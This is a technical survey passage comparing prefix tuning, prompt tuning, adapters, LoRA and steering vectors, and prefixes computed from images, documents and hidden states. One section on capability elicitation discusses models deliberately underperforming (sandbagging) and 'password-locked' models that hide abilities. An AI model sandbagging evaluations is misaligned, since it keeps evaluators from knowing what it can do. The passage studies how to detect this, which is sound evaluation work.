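Petrov and colleagues also proved in 2023 that a single free vector can control a model built for the purpose far more than a single real token can. With a vocabulary of ten words, a one-word input and a one-word reply, there are ten billion ways to assign a reply to each input. A prompt of one real word can select at most ten of them, whereas one free vector can select any. The vector works as a lookup table, and the frozen model reads the entry for the given input. No ordinary model is built like this, but LLaMA-7B showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Prompts of one real token gave 24,426 different completions, while varying one free vector gave at least 46,812.

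The same three researchers proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) that, with suitable frozen weights, a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. Each prefix position is a control point. Its key marks a location on the sphere, and its value stores what the function should return there. An input near that location has a large dot product with the key, so the head gives the stored value a high weight. With enough control points, the head can approximate the function to any precision by interpolating between the stored values. The input must lie on a sphere because, for vectors of equal length, a larger dot product always means a smaller distance.

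This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two concern different terms of the $\lambda$ equation. The 2023 argument is about $o_T$, where relative attention among text tokens stays the same. The 2024 construction gives the head a single input vector, so there is no attention among text tokens to rearrange, and the function is stored in $o_P$. Petrov (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* that universality comes from attention's ability to approximate smooth functions, without any change to attention over the content. However, the construction needs the input to redistribute attention sharply among the prefix positions, and that distribution hardly changed in the trained prefixes of 2023.

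The 2024 theorem also makes strong assumptions. "Pretrained" in the title refers to weights constructed for the proof, not learned from text. Extending the result from single vectors to whole sequences requires the model's depth to grow in proportion to the sequence length. The upper bound on the required prefix length is also very large. For inputs on an $m$-dimensional sphere, with $m$ at least 8, it grows as the error to the power $-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)$. When $m$ is 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{114}$, though a much shorter prefix might be enough. The result also doesn't hold for all weights. The first version of the 2023 paper gives the example of a feed-forward network with an all-zero weight matrix, which erases the input before any later prefix can act on it.

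Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that one attention layer with random, untrained weights is almost always enough, so the weights do not need to be specially constructed. They place prompt vectors before a single input vector, and choose them by solving linear equations so that the attention scores match those of a standard interpolation method. They also raise the scores of all the prompt vectors together, which makes the input's attention to itself negligible and pushes $\lambda$ in the equation above towards 1.

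Their bounds are far more practical. For continuous functions on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ with $n$ prompt vectors, in the smoothest case they consider. Halving the bound takes about 4 times as many vectors when $d$ is 2, and 64 times as many when $d$ is 10. The vectors also get longer as precision increases, so they may lie far from any that occur during a language model's training. Since even a random layer can represent these functions, expressive power is weak evidence that a prefix can use what a model learned in training, or that gradient descent will find the right prefix.

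Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested prefixes found by gradient descent in a setting where they could calculate the ideal prediction. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. The ideal predictor estimates the bias from the flips so far, and a prompt of real tokens works like imaginary earlier flips. They then adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained vectors at the input gave optimal predictions and did better than the best of the 64 possible six-flip prompts.

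An ideal predictor for a random choice between two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, starts at 50% and moves quickly towards one of the two biases. Balanced imaginary flips make the original predictor start at 50%, but they also make it slower to move. Training the weights could adapt the networks to this task, but trained input vectors could not do so optimally, even though they are not limited to imitating real flips. Trained vectors also made some untrained transformers predict well, as one would expect from Hsu and Lai's theorem. This account does not depend on attention patterns. It gives a practical rule similar to the one from the sorting experiments, which is that a prefix works best when the target is one of the tasks the model learned in training.

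### Taking the prefix out of the softmax

Wang et al. (ICLR 2026) attribute the poor results of prefix tuning to $\lambda$ itself. Because the prefix and the text share one softmax, any attention the prefix gains comes from the text. If all positions have equal attention scores, a 16-position prefix gets 44% of the attention before a 20-token text and 0.2% before an 8,000-token text. A long prefix may therefore leave too little attention for the input, and a long input, such as a chain of reasoning, may do the same to the prefix.

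The evidence for this trade-off is suggestive. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the longer prefix disturbed the model more: similarity to the original model was 0.880 with 16 prefix positions and 0.796 with 64. The trade-off would also help explain why Li and Liang's scores peaked at a certain prefix length. However, $\lambda$ depends on more than length, because training can also raise the scores of the prefix keys. In the earlier example, a score difference of 3 raised $\lambda$ from 3.8% to 45%. Setting these scores is difficult because the same keys have to suit texts of very different lengths.

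Their alternative, PrefixMemory-Tuning, keeps the original attention output at full strength and adds a separate term. They derive it from the $\lambda$ equation in several steps. They first replace $\lambda$ with a constant, so that the balance no longer depends on length. They then approximate $e$ to the score with a product of two simpler functions, $\phi(q)$ for the query and $\phi(k_j)$ for each prefix key. This makes it possible to add up the keys and values of the whole prefix in one matrix before any query arrives. Finally, they train that matrix, $M$, directly and drop the remaining division:

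$$\text{output} = o_T + \phi(q)^\top M$$

No prefix positions remain. The added term still depends on the query, but its capacity depends on the size of $M$ instead of the number of positions. In the reported measurements, it also changed the model's outputs in many more directions than an ordinary prefix did. Petrov and colleagues had noticed that ordinary prefixes were weak in this respect.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three classification tasks, with one training example per class. The tasks were to identify the emotion in a comment (GoEmotions, 28 classes), the subject of an encyclopedia abstract (DBpedia, 14 classes), and the answer to a question about dates (BigBench, 6 classes). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training sets.

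| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
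| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4 points on average and LoRA by 8.1. The lead over LoRA depends partly on how LoRA is trained. It fell to just over 3 points against LoRA+, which gives LoRA's two matrices different learning rates.

With LLaMA2, ordinary prefix tuning scored less than five points above chance on the six-way BigBench task. The setup may be partly responsible for this poor result. Wang and colleagues report a single constant learning rate of 0.00002, and Li and Liang had found that directly trained prefixes are sensitive to this setting. The new method both moves the prefix out of the softmax and replaces the prefix vectors with a freely trained matrix, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the first change. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept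 and acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested its separate parts.

The larger experiments compared PrefixMemory-Tuning only with LoRA. After training on 50,000 critiques of mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.0% on AMC23 with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 47.5% with LoRA. The scores were 23.3% and 16.7% on AIME24, and 62.5% and 23.9% on Minerva-Math. The Minerva-Math gap is hard to interpret because increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 critiques raised PrefixMemory-Tuning's score there by 37 points but left its AMC23 score unchanged. The models trained in these experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold for the much larger models now in use.

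## How prefix tuning differs from prompt tuning, adapters and LoRA

Prompt tuning, prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA all train a small set of parameters and leave the model's original weights frozen. They differ in where those parameters enter the computation, which affects the resources needed to run the adapted model and what we can infer from a successful result about abilities the model already had.

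### Where the trained numbers enter

Prompt tuning changes only the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed $p$ trained vectors before the $n$ embeddings of the text and let the frozen model process the combined sequence:

$$[P_e; X_e] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

Here $P_e$ holds the trained vectors, $X_e$ holds the text embeddings, and $e$ is the length of one embedding. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt because they need not match real words. For the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers.

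Prefix tuning adds trained keys $P_k$ and values $P_v$ in every layer. In the notation of He and colleagues, each attention head becomes:

$$\text{head} = \text{Attn}\big(xW_q,\ [P_k; CW_k],\ [P_v; CW_v]\big)$$

The vector at the current position is $x$, the text vectors it can attend to are $C$, and the $W$ matrices are frozen. The frozen layers update a soft prompt's vectors just as they update word vectors. In T5's encoder, attention runs in both directions, so these updates also depend on the text, and the soft prompt's hidden states vary between inputs. A trained prefix has the same keys and values for every input.

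Adapters are small networks inserted into each layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put one after the attention step and another after the feed-forward network. Each takes the output $h$ of that step and adds a correction:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces $h$ from $d$ numbers to $m$, where $m$ is much smaller, $f$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers. With biases, one adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 132,160 when $d$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 64. Both matrices start near zero, so the model initially behaves almost as it did without the adapter. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT-large scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, although the adapters had 3.6% as many parameters as the model.

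He et al. showed that a prefix has nearly the same form as an adapter. The prefix keys correspond to $W_{\text{down}}$, the softmax to $f$, and the prefix values to $W_{\text{up}}$, so the number of prefix positions corresponds to $m$. However, a prefix computes its correction from the input to the attention step, whereas an adapter uses the output. A prefix also scales down the original output, which an adapter leaves unscaled.

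LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, added the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands these to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ is usually small. In GPT-3, a query matrix has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million entries, but a rank-1 update has only 24,576 trained numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

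### All four methods on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues applied all four methods to GPT-3. The table gives the settings for their main results. Their versions of prompt tuning and prefix tuning put eight of the trained positions after the input.

| Method | Parameters trained | Context positions used | Extra computation after training | Can different tasks share a batch? | Can it be merged into the weights? |
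|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 3.2 million | 264 | Every layer processes 264 more positions | Yes | No |
| Prefix tuning | 20.2 million | 16 | Attention covers 16 more positions in every layer | Yes | No |
| Adapters | 7.1 or 40.1 million | 0 | Two small networks run in every layer | Yes, if the server picks the right adapters for each request | No |
| LoRA | 4.7 or 37.7 million | 0 | None once merged | Only if unmerged | Yes |

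The soft prompt took up 13% of GPT-3's 2,048-token context, which matters less for models with longer contexts. Adapters use no context but slow the model down, because each can run only after the previous step finishes. In GPT-2 Medium, a single request of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 32 requests of 512 tokens each, adapters added only 2% or 3% to the time, because the processor had enough other work to run in parallel.

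LoRA has no nonlinearity between $A$ and $B$, so an operator can add their product to $W_0$ once and run the model at its original speed. But the merged weights then apply to every request in the batch. To mix tasks, the server has to keep the updates separate, which takes some extra computation. Soft prompts and prefixes leave the model's weights unchanged, so each request in a batch can use its own prompt or prefix.

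LoRA also gave the best results. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, the best LoRA setting scored 74.0%, full fine-tuning 73.8%, adapters 73.2%, prefix tuning 70.1% and prompt tuning 63.1%. The differences were smaller on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA scored 91.7% there, prefix tuning 89.5% and prompt tuning 88.6%. Combining LoRA with a soft prompt gave better results on WikiSQL than using either alone.

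Li and Liang found that prefixes did especially well with small training sets, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-3. With 100 examples from MNLI, prompt tuning scored 37.6%, hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Prefix tuning did better but was still far behind LoRA. The gap narrowed with more examples.

### Prompt tuning and model size

In 2021, prompt tuning seemed likely to improve as models grew. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for five sizes of T5 and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning was clearly worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller models but caught up at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single trained vector gave strong results, and the choice of starting values no longer mattered.

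Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, prompt tuning scored 67.2% with the 335-million-parameter BERT-large, against 77.7% for full fine-tuning. With the 10-billion-parameter GLM, prompt tuning scored 88.8% and full fine-tuning 88.7%.

A larger model isn't enough for prompt tuning to match full fine-tuning. GPT-3 is about 16 times larger than the largest T5, yet prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning by 10.7 points on WikiSQL. One possible reason is that most SuperGLUE answers are short labels, while a database query has to be correct in every part. Pretraining may also matter. T5's pretraining taught it to fill gaps in text, and several of the middle-sized models never learned to produce a valid label from a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before tuning prompts.

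Prompt tuning had an advantage over full fine-tuning on unfamiliar material, as prefix tuning did in Li and Liang's experiments. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, T5 had an F1 score of 66.8 on textbook questions with a soft prompt and 54.3 with full fine-tuning. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Full fine-tuning scored one or two points higher on two other datasets.

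### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

LoRA has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the standard method, prefix tuning and prompt tuning as niche methods, and adapters as rarely used. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that prompt and prefix methods typically do not adapt the feed-forward networks directly. LoRA can adapt these networks, which researchers often suspect store factual knowledge.

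Prefix tuning scored far below LoRA in the broadest recent comparison. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 27 datasets. The model averaged 80.1 with LoRA, 50.0 with prompt tuning and 45.9 with prefix tuning, compared with about 57 before adaptation. Both prompt-based methods therefore made the model worse overall.

These results probably reflect how the methods were trained more than what prefixes can do. Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every method. Hu and colleagues chose a separate rate for each method, and their rate for prompt tuning was ten times that of Belanec and colleagues. Lester and colleagues, with a different optimiser, used 0.3. In the Llama tests, prompt tuning scored 59.9 on MNLI and the original model scored 59.2, which suggests that training the vectors had very little effect.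 Prefix tuning was erratic. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, it raised the score from 56.7 to 85.7, close to LoRA's 88.0. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, it lowered the score from 73.8 to 7.5. Belanec and colleagues note that prompt-based methods sometimes collapsed into predicting a single class, and that tuning the settings for each dataset would probably help.

*PEFT-Factory* (2025) reports the same unevenness in a model with 1 billion parameters. Prefix tuning scored between 88.8 and 96.3 on three datasets and 0.8 on the fourth.

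*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on English examples and tested them in other languages. Prefix tuning beat LoRA by up to 4–6% with a similar number of parameters. This fits the earlier results on unfamiliar topics, though the comparison covers only one small LoRA setting. On current evidence, a prefix can compete with LoRA when it trains successfully, but LoRA is much more likely to work without careful tuning.

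### Borderline cases

The names of these methods don't reliably indicate what they do. P-tuning v2 is prefix tuning, judging by where its learned vectors enter the model, though its name suggests prompt tuning. Liu and colleagues themselves call it "not conceptually novel". Unlike Li and Liang's method, it also adds a newly trained classifier that converts the final hidden states into labels, so a good score may be partly due to the classifier. The word "adapter" is used just as loosely, and in *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, it covers a whole family of efficient training methods.

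A steering vector is a harder case. It is a vector $b$ that a programmer adds directly to a hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + b$$

The usual way to obtain a steering vector is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's, though it can also be trained by gradient descent. Like a prefix, it is a vector from outside the text. But it occupies no position, so later tokens cannot attend to it and it takes no attention away from other tokens. Unlike the change LoRA makes to a layer's output, the added vector does not depend on the input. It most closely resembles the nearly constant bias that Petrov and colleagues found trained prefixes add to the output of attention.

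Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer and added it at every position. They called this a shift adapter, though it contains no network. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 62.0% for the original models, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift had about 40,000 parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million.

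On nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying the input, trained steering vectors produced the desired behaviour 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the best of three methods that extract vectors from hidden states. When one steering vector fails, a different one may therefore still work.

### Finding an ability or adding one

Evaluators often want to know what a model could do given the right input. A failed written prompt proves little, since a better one may exist, and the model might also be hiding the ability. Training is a more thorough search, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities. But training may create the ability that the evaluators were looking for.

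*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes prompt tuning as a way round this. A soft prompt leaves the model's internal operations unchanged, so a success shows that some input can produce the behaviour from the existing weights. Adapters and LoRA change those operations. Nordby also considers prefixes at every layer less suitable, because they act on the model's inner layers, not only through its input.

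The number of vectors gives a measure of how accessible the behaviour is. Nordby defines the distance from model $M$ to a behaviour as the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss, a measure of error, down to a threshold $T$ on data $D$:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

One experiment trained soft prompts to make small models repeat a string indefinitely. For a one-token string, a single vector reduced the loss of a 410-million-parameter model from 19.8 to 0.158. For a nine-token string, the loss was 2.82 with one vector, 0.557 with 16 and 0.0023 with 64. If the threshold is 0.2, the first behaviour is therefore at distance 1, and the second is at a distance of more than 16 and at most 64. As a check, Nordby also tried to improve the model's ordinary next-token prediction on the kind of text it had learned from. The loss was 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with 64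 vectors, so the check showed no sign of hidden predictive ability.

A failure is weak evidence that an ability is absent, because problems with training can also cause it. Nordby found training unstable on the repetition task, and Belanec and colleagues' results show that a soft prompt can do very badly with unsuitable settings.

Even when training succeeds, the learned vectors may match no text that a user could type, and finding them requires access to the model's weights. The vectors can also supply information about the task instead of only drawing out abilities the model already has. The 100-vector soft prompts in *PEFT-Bench* held 409,600 numbers, enough to store a good deal about a task. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers the extreme case, an untrained layer, which has no abilities to draw out. Success with one vector is therefore better evidence of the model's own abilities than success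 that needs hundreds.

LoRA does not always add an ability. Gröger and colleagues split the change LoRA makes into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. The average alone kept 85% of LoRA's improvement on the 17 tasks. They conclude that the original model usually has the ability already and that training only teaches the model to use it. However, LoRA kept 61% of its improvement when they removed the average, so the average was often enough but not essential.

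LoRA did seem to add something in an experiment on early versions of OLMo-2-7B, whose training checkpoints are public. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while the constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41. Most likely, the early model had not yet learned most of these scripts well enough for a constant shift to make it write in them.

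Even a constant shift can store new information. Gröger and colleagues invented a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary rules that the models could not have known, and training a shift taught the models these rules as well as LoRA did. The models could already use a table, but they had to learn its contents in training. So we cannot tell whether an ability is new from the method used to train it. Gröger and colleagues suggest checking whether the improvement extends to inputs that were absent from training, since memorised answers would not help with those.

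Testing the model before and after training also doesn't show whether training taught it a fact or brought out one it already knew. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) treats a model as lacking a fact if it answers the question wrongly, but a model that knew the answer and withheld it would also answer wrongly. To study that case, researchers build "password-locked" models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a certain string. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that training may recover abilities more easily from these models than from a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goals.

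## Prefixes computed from an external vector

A fixed prefix contains no information about the particular input, so passing on an image, a document or another model's hidden states requires computing a new prefix for each input. Researchers use the words "prefix" and "soft prompt" for both kinds, but training a fixed prefix produces the vectors themselves, while training a computed prefix produces a function that computes the vectors from each input.

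Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind drew this distinction five months after Li and Liang's paper, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). They built a system called Frozen that answers questions about pictures, and described it as a form of "image-conditional prefix tuning". Its vectors enter only at the input, so in that respect it is closer to prompt tuning.

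### The evidence encoder and its training

The function is the evidence encoder, $g_\psi$, with trainable parameters $\psi$. It takes an external vector $e$ and returns $K$ vectors, each as wide as the reader model's embeddings:

$$[v_1, \dots, v_K] = g_\psi(e), \qquad v_j \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

The simplest encoder is a single matrix that maps $e$ to $K \times d$ numbers, which are then split into $K$ vectors. If $e$ has 2,048 entries, $d$ is 4,096 and $K$ is 2, the matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A fixed prefix of two vectors has 8,192 numbers, so storing the encoder takes far more memory than storing one of its outputs.

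The reader then processes the $K$ vectors, the text $x$ and the output $y$ as one sequence. As in prefix tuning, the training loss covers only the output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_K, x, y_{<i})$$

Nobody has to specify the prefix vectors, because training adjusts the encoder to make the correct output more probable. However, training teaches the encoder to use $e$ only if doing so improves the predictions. An encoder with a constant term can ignore $e$ and return the same vectors every time, which would be a fixed prefix. A good score therefore does not by itself show that the reader used the evidence.

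### Images as prefixes

In Frozen, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues combined an image network with a 7-billion-parameter language model whose weights stayed fixed. They trained the image network from scratch on about three million captioned pictures. A linear map turned the network's final vector into two prefix vectors, which worked better than one or four. They trained the system only to write captions, but it could also answer questions about pictures. The table gives its percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a set of such questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

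| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Language model frozen, all images blacked out in training | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Language model fine-tuned | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The second row is in effect a fixed prefix, because the encoder could learn only one constant prefix with every image blacked out. The images added 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 points with four. Most of the accuracy came from the language model guessing a likely answer from the question. Fine-tuning the language model gave worse results than the blind version, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute to the small number of captions compared with the text the model originally learned from.

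Later systems started from a pretrained image encoder. In *ClipCap*, Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on more than 400 million pairs of images and descriptions. They froze CLIP and trained a network to map CLIP's output to prefix vectors for GPT-2. They tried both a small MLP and a transformer as the mapping network, and either froze GPT-2 or fine-tuned it. The scores below are CIDEr scores for captions on the COCO dataset. CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and gives more weight to informative words.

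| Mapping network | GPT-2 frozen | GPT-2 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 92.4 | 108.4 |
| Transformer | 113.1 | 109.8 |

A frozen reader needed the stronger encoder, the transformer, because the encoder had to do all the translation. When the reader was fine-tuned, the choice of encoder made almost no difference. The transformer also received a set of trained constants along with the image, and Mokady and colleagues suggest that these adjust GPT-2 to the task. If so, the prefix was partly fixed and partly computed from the image. On Conceptual Captions, a dataset with more varied styles, the fine-tuned reader with an MLP outscored the frozen reader with a transformer, 87.3 to 71.8.

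In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested whether a linear map was enough to connect an image encoder to a language model. They froze the encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only the map between them. For the CLIP encoder, the map had 12.6 million weights, about 0.2% of the size of GPT-J. They compared encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. CLIP was trained on images with full descriptions, NF-ResNet-50 on images with category names, and BEIT on images alone.

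| Image encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Captions naming the right animal | VQA accuracy, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | | | 37.0% |

When GPT-J named the wrong animal from a BEIT prefix, it usually chose one closely related to the right one. Linear probes suggested that this was because BEIT's own vectors contained less information about fine categories, so the map had less to pass on. BEIT's caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 after fine-tuning on image classification.

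The BEIT prefix also made answers to questions worse than giving the model no image, so a model can do worse with evidence it can only partly interpret than with none. The prefix's length may have contributed, since BEIT used 196 vectors per image and NF-ResNet-50 used 2. Merullo and colleagues did not control for this difference. However, CLIP's 144 vectors did no such harm, so the content of BEIT's vectors must have mattered too.

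*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which used the same linear form, $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds CLIP's features for parts of the image and $H$ holds the prefix vectors. CLIP stayed frozen throughout training. The first stage trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. The second trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. The loss covered only the assistant's answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaVA's answers scored 85.1% as high as GPT-4's. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, adds that training $W$ alone was enough for chat but took longer.

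### Documents as single vectors

Search systems often store each document as one vector and look for documents whose vectors are close to the question's vector. Normally, the language model then receives the full text of those documents. *xRAG* (2024) instead uses a two-layer MLP to turn the stored vector into a single prefix vector, which replaces the document's text. Training updates only the MLP, while the search model and the language model stay frozen.

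Training had two stages. The frozen language model first had to reproduce each document from its vector, which taught the MLP to produce vectors the model could interpret. The researchers then used about a million examples of questions and other tasks that depend on a document. In this stage they added a second loss, which penalised differences between the model's predictions with the vector and its predictions with the full text:

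$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid \text{full text}) \,\|\, p(y \mid \text{vector})\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. The table shows Mistral-7B's results on two of the six tasks, HotpotQA (combining several facts) and FactKG (judging whether a claim is true), and the average over all six.

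| What the model receives with the question | Tokens or vectors | Average | HotpotQA | FactKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 36.5 | 27.0 | 54.8 |
| One word chosen from the document | 1 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 59.6 |
| One computed vector | 1 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 63.1 |
| The full document | 175 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 67.8 |

A computed vector helped much more than a real word in the same position. It gave more than four fifths of the full document's benefit on average, but only about three fifths on HotpotQA, where details probably matter more. With Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, the vector scored slightly higher than the full text (46.9 versus 46.2). The researchers suggest that misleading documents may do less harm when compressed.

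### How current image models differ

According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), the dominant design still joins a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, often through a linear projection or a small MLP. But developers now train more of the system. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors enter the context like any other token embedding, but the developers trained the encoder, the connecting MLP and the language model together (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

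Freezing the language model now looks like a limitation for images. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that freezing a text-only model seems to limit its understanding of other kinds of input. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), developers are also increasingly training on images from the start, so that a model does not have to fit them into a space learned from text alone. Even when developers add vision later, a ready-made encoder may not be the best choice. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), it did worse than one trained from scratch with the language model, mostly on charts and on reading text in images. Removing the encoder altogether also gave worse results.

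These findings apply only partly to hidden states, because an image model needs to learn a new kind of input, whereas a language model's hidden states already come from processing text.

### What is different about hidden states

An image encoder usually supplies features from a fixed set of layers, but hidden states can come from any layer and any token of the target model, which creates several mismatches with the reader model.

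A state from the middle of the target model contains the results of many layers of processing, so it does not resemble the token embeddings that a reader's first layer normally receives. States from different depths also differ from one another. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained readers on states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target and wrote the layer number in the prompt. The evidence encoder in *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a system for detecting wrong answers, instead receives a learned vector for each layer and returns 16 prefix vectors.

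The best source layer has to be found by experiment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that the best single layer of Qwen3-8B was at 62% of the model's depth. Supplying five neighbouring layers worked even better, but the longer input slowed training.

The vector's scale can also differ from that of the reader's activations. Its length, or norm, can vary with the layer and the way researchers obtained it. For example, some activation oracles receive the difference between two models' hidden states instead of a hidden state. Without rescaling, the vector may overwhelm the reader's activations or hardly affect them.

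Where a vector is inserted can also affect the result, even when the vector stays the same. A state from the 300th token of the target's text must be placed in the reader's much shorter prompt, among different words. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) packs a prompt into one vector and injects it near a placeholder token. The choice of placeholder made little difference, but accuracy fell as the injection moved further from it.

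A reader that starts as a copy of the target model uses the same coordinates for its hidden states, but a different model needs a conversion. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same ordinary text and collects their hidden states at each token. It then fits a map $A(x) = Wx + b$ that predicts the reader's states from the target's, keeping both models frozen. This requires no labelled examples, but both models must split text into the same tokens.

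Their aim was to explain features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts, ideally with one concept for each direction. A direction describes a change in a hidden state, so they converted the change that it makes:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The constant $b$ cancels here but would not for a whole hidden state, so the right conversion depends on what kind of vector one injects.

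### Where the vector enters, and how strongly

Prepending gives the reader the encoder's vectors followed by the embeddings of the text:

$$[g_\psi(e);\ \text{Emb}(x)]$$

A second design writes a placeholder token into the prompt and replaces its embedding. Natural language autoencoders use this method. They train one model to describe a hidden state in English and another to reconstruct the state from the description. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it, the hidden state $v$ enters where the embedding of a word normally would. With a fixed scaling constant $c$, the placeholder's vector becomes

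$$h_i = c\,v$$

In both designs, the first layer receives a vector that contains no token embedding. Replacement mainly makes it easier to refer to the vector in the surrounding text, and it often uses the hidden state without a separate encoder.

Activation oracles keep the placeholder's own activation $h$ and add the hidden state to it, after the reader's second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

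Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm of $h$. Dividing $v$ by its own norm leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as the existing activation $h$. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), which has norm 5, and $v$ is (0, 40). The added vector is (0, 5), so $h'$ is (3, 9). If $v$ were (0, 4000), $h'$ would be the same. This rescaling allows vectors from many sources to be used without calibrating each one, but it removes any information in the vector's length.

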